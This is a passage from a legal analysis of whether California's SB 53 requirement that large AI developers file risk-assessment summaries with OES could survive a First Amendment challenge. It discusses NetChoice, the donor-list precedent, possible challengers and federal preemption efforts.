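The lack of a standard format also makes the benefits of the summaries harder to prove. The Legislature's findings call for "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective reporting," but the sentence on summaries sets no format and leaves the contents to each developer. In *NetChoice*, the judges criticized questions so general that they gave businesses little help in identifying real dangers. A challenger could make the same criticism of a summary that may contain only a page of generalities. California could fit the requirement more closely to its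 purpose by asking for test results, as long as it did not also ask for the company's views on contested subjects.

### Whether OES is collecting too much

Every large developer has to file summaries, whether or not OES suspects it of anything. The donor-list rule that the Supreme Court struck down in 2021 also applied regardless of suspicion. If OES read a summary only after an accident, a challenger could fairly compare the summaries to the thousands of donor lists that California collected and hardly used.

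The differences are more important. The attorney general already learned of suspicious charities from complaints and could request a donor list when the office needed one. SB 53 requires summaries only from the few companies that meet its thresholds for both computing power and revenue. Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, and OES cannot subpoena an assessment of a danger it has never heard of, so a later, targeted demand would not work as well as the summaries.

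A challenger could still propose narrower rules, such as requiring developers to keep their assessments and produce them on request, as under California's children's law, or to file only when an assessment finds a risk above some threshold. The first rule would spare companies the work of writing summaries, but OES would have to guess when to ask. The second would reduce the number of filings, but it would leave the company to make the most important judgment, whether a risk is high enough to report, and each filing would be an admission that it was.

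Under intermediate scrutiny, the state does not have to choose the least restrictive rule, so these alternatives would probably not lead a court to strike down the summary requirement. They would be more likely to do so under strict scrutiny. OES could protect itself by recording how it uses the filings, for example to plan emergency exercises or to spot the same weakness at several companies. California lost the donor case partly because its officials had never considered whether they needed every list. Evidence gathered only after a lawsuit begins is also less persuasive.

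A leak would also damage the state's case. The judges in *NetChoice* accepted that confidentiality might make a report less burdensome, which would help California at the tailoring stage. The state could not rely much on that argument if summaries appeared online, as the donor lists did.

### Possible challengers and federal action

No lawsuit against the summaries appears to have been reported, and the prominent lawsuits over AI disclosure concern other laws. xAI is challenging AB 2013, and in April 2026 it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds, according to *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis by the privacy association IAPP. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a ruling on AB 2013 could undermine other transparency laws, including ones already in force. The effect of an xAI win on SB 53 would depend on the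 court's reasoning. A narrow definition of commercial speech would hurt the summaries only if judges also applied strict scrutiny by default to reports to agencies. A ruling that recognized a general right not to disclose facts would threaten the summaries directly.

Developers may have little reason to sue over the summaries. A company can comply with a short document in its own words, and a lawsuit would draw attention to what it did not want to write. A challenge to the duty as a whole would be hard to win under *Moody*, because some applications of the duty, such as requiring a summary of test results, are probably lawful. A company that challenged the duty only as applied to itself might have to show a judge the assessment it wanted to keep private, though it could ask to file it under seal. A First Amendment claim is perhaps more likely to arise as a defense, if the attorney general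 sues a developer for a thin or missing summary.

Supporters of transparency laws have focused on public disclosure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to promote accurate information about commercial products. That argument fits AB 2013 better than it fits a confidential filing about a model that is not for sale. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey on the three states' laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This supports the policy behind the summaries, and a state could use it to argue that a flexible reporting duty is milder than direct regulation of how companies build models.

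The federal government has been less supportive of state laws. A December 2025 executive order raised concerns about compelling AI companies to report information. The order could encourage a developer to sue, though a president cannot decide what the First Amendment requires.

Congress could also make the dispute over state summaries irrelevant. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan pair of House members has proposed barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so a developer could raise many of the same objections to the federal requirement.
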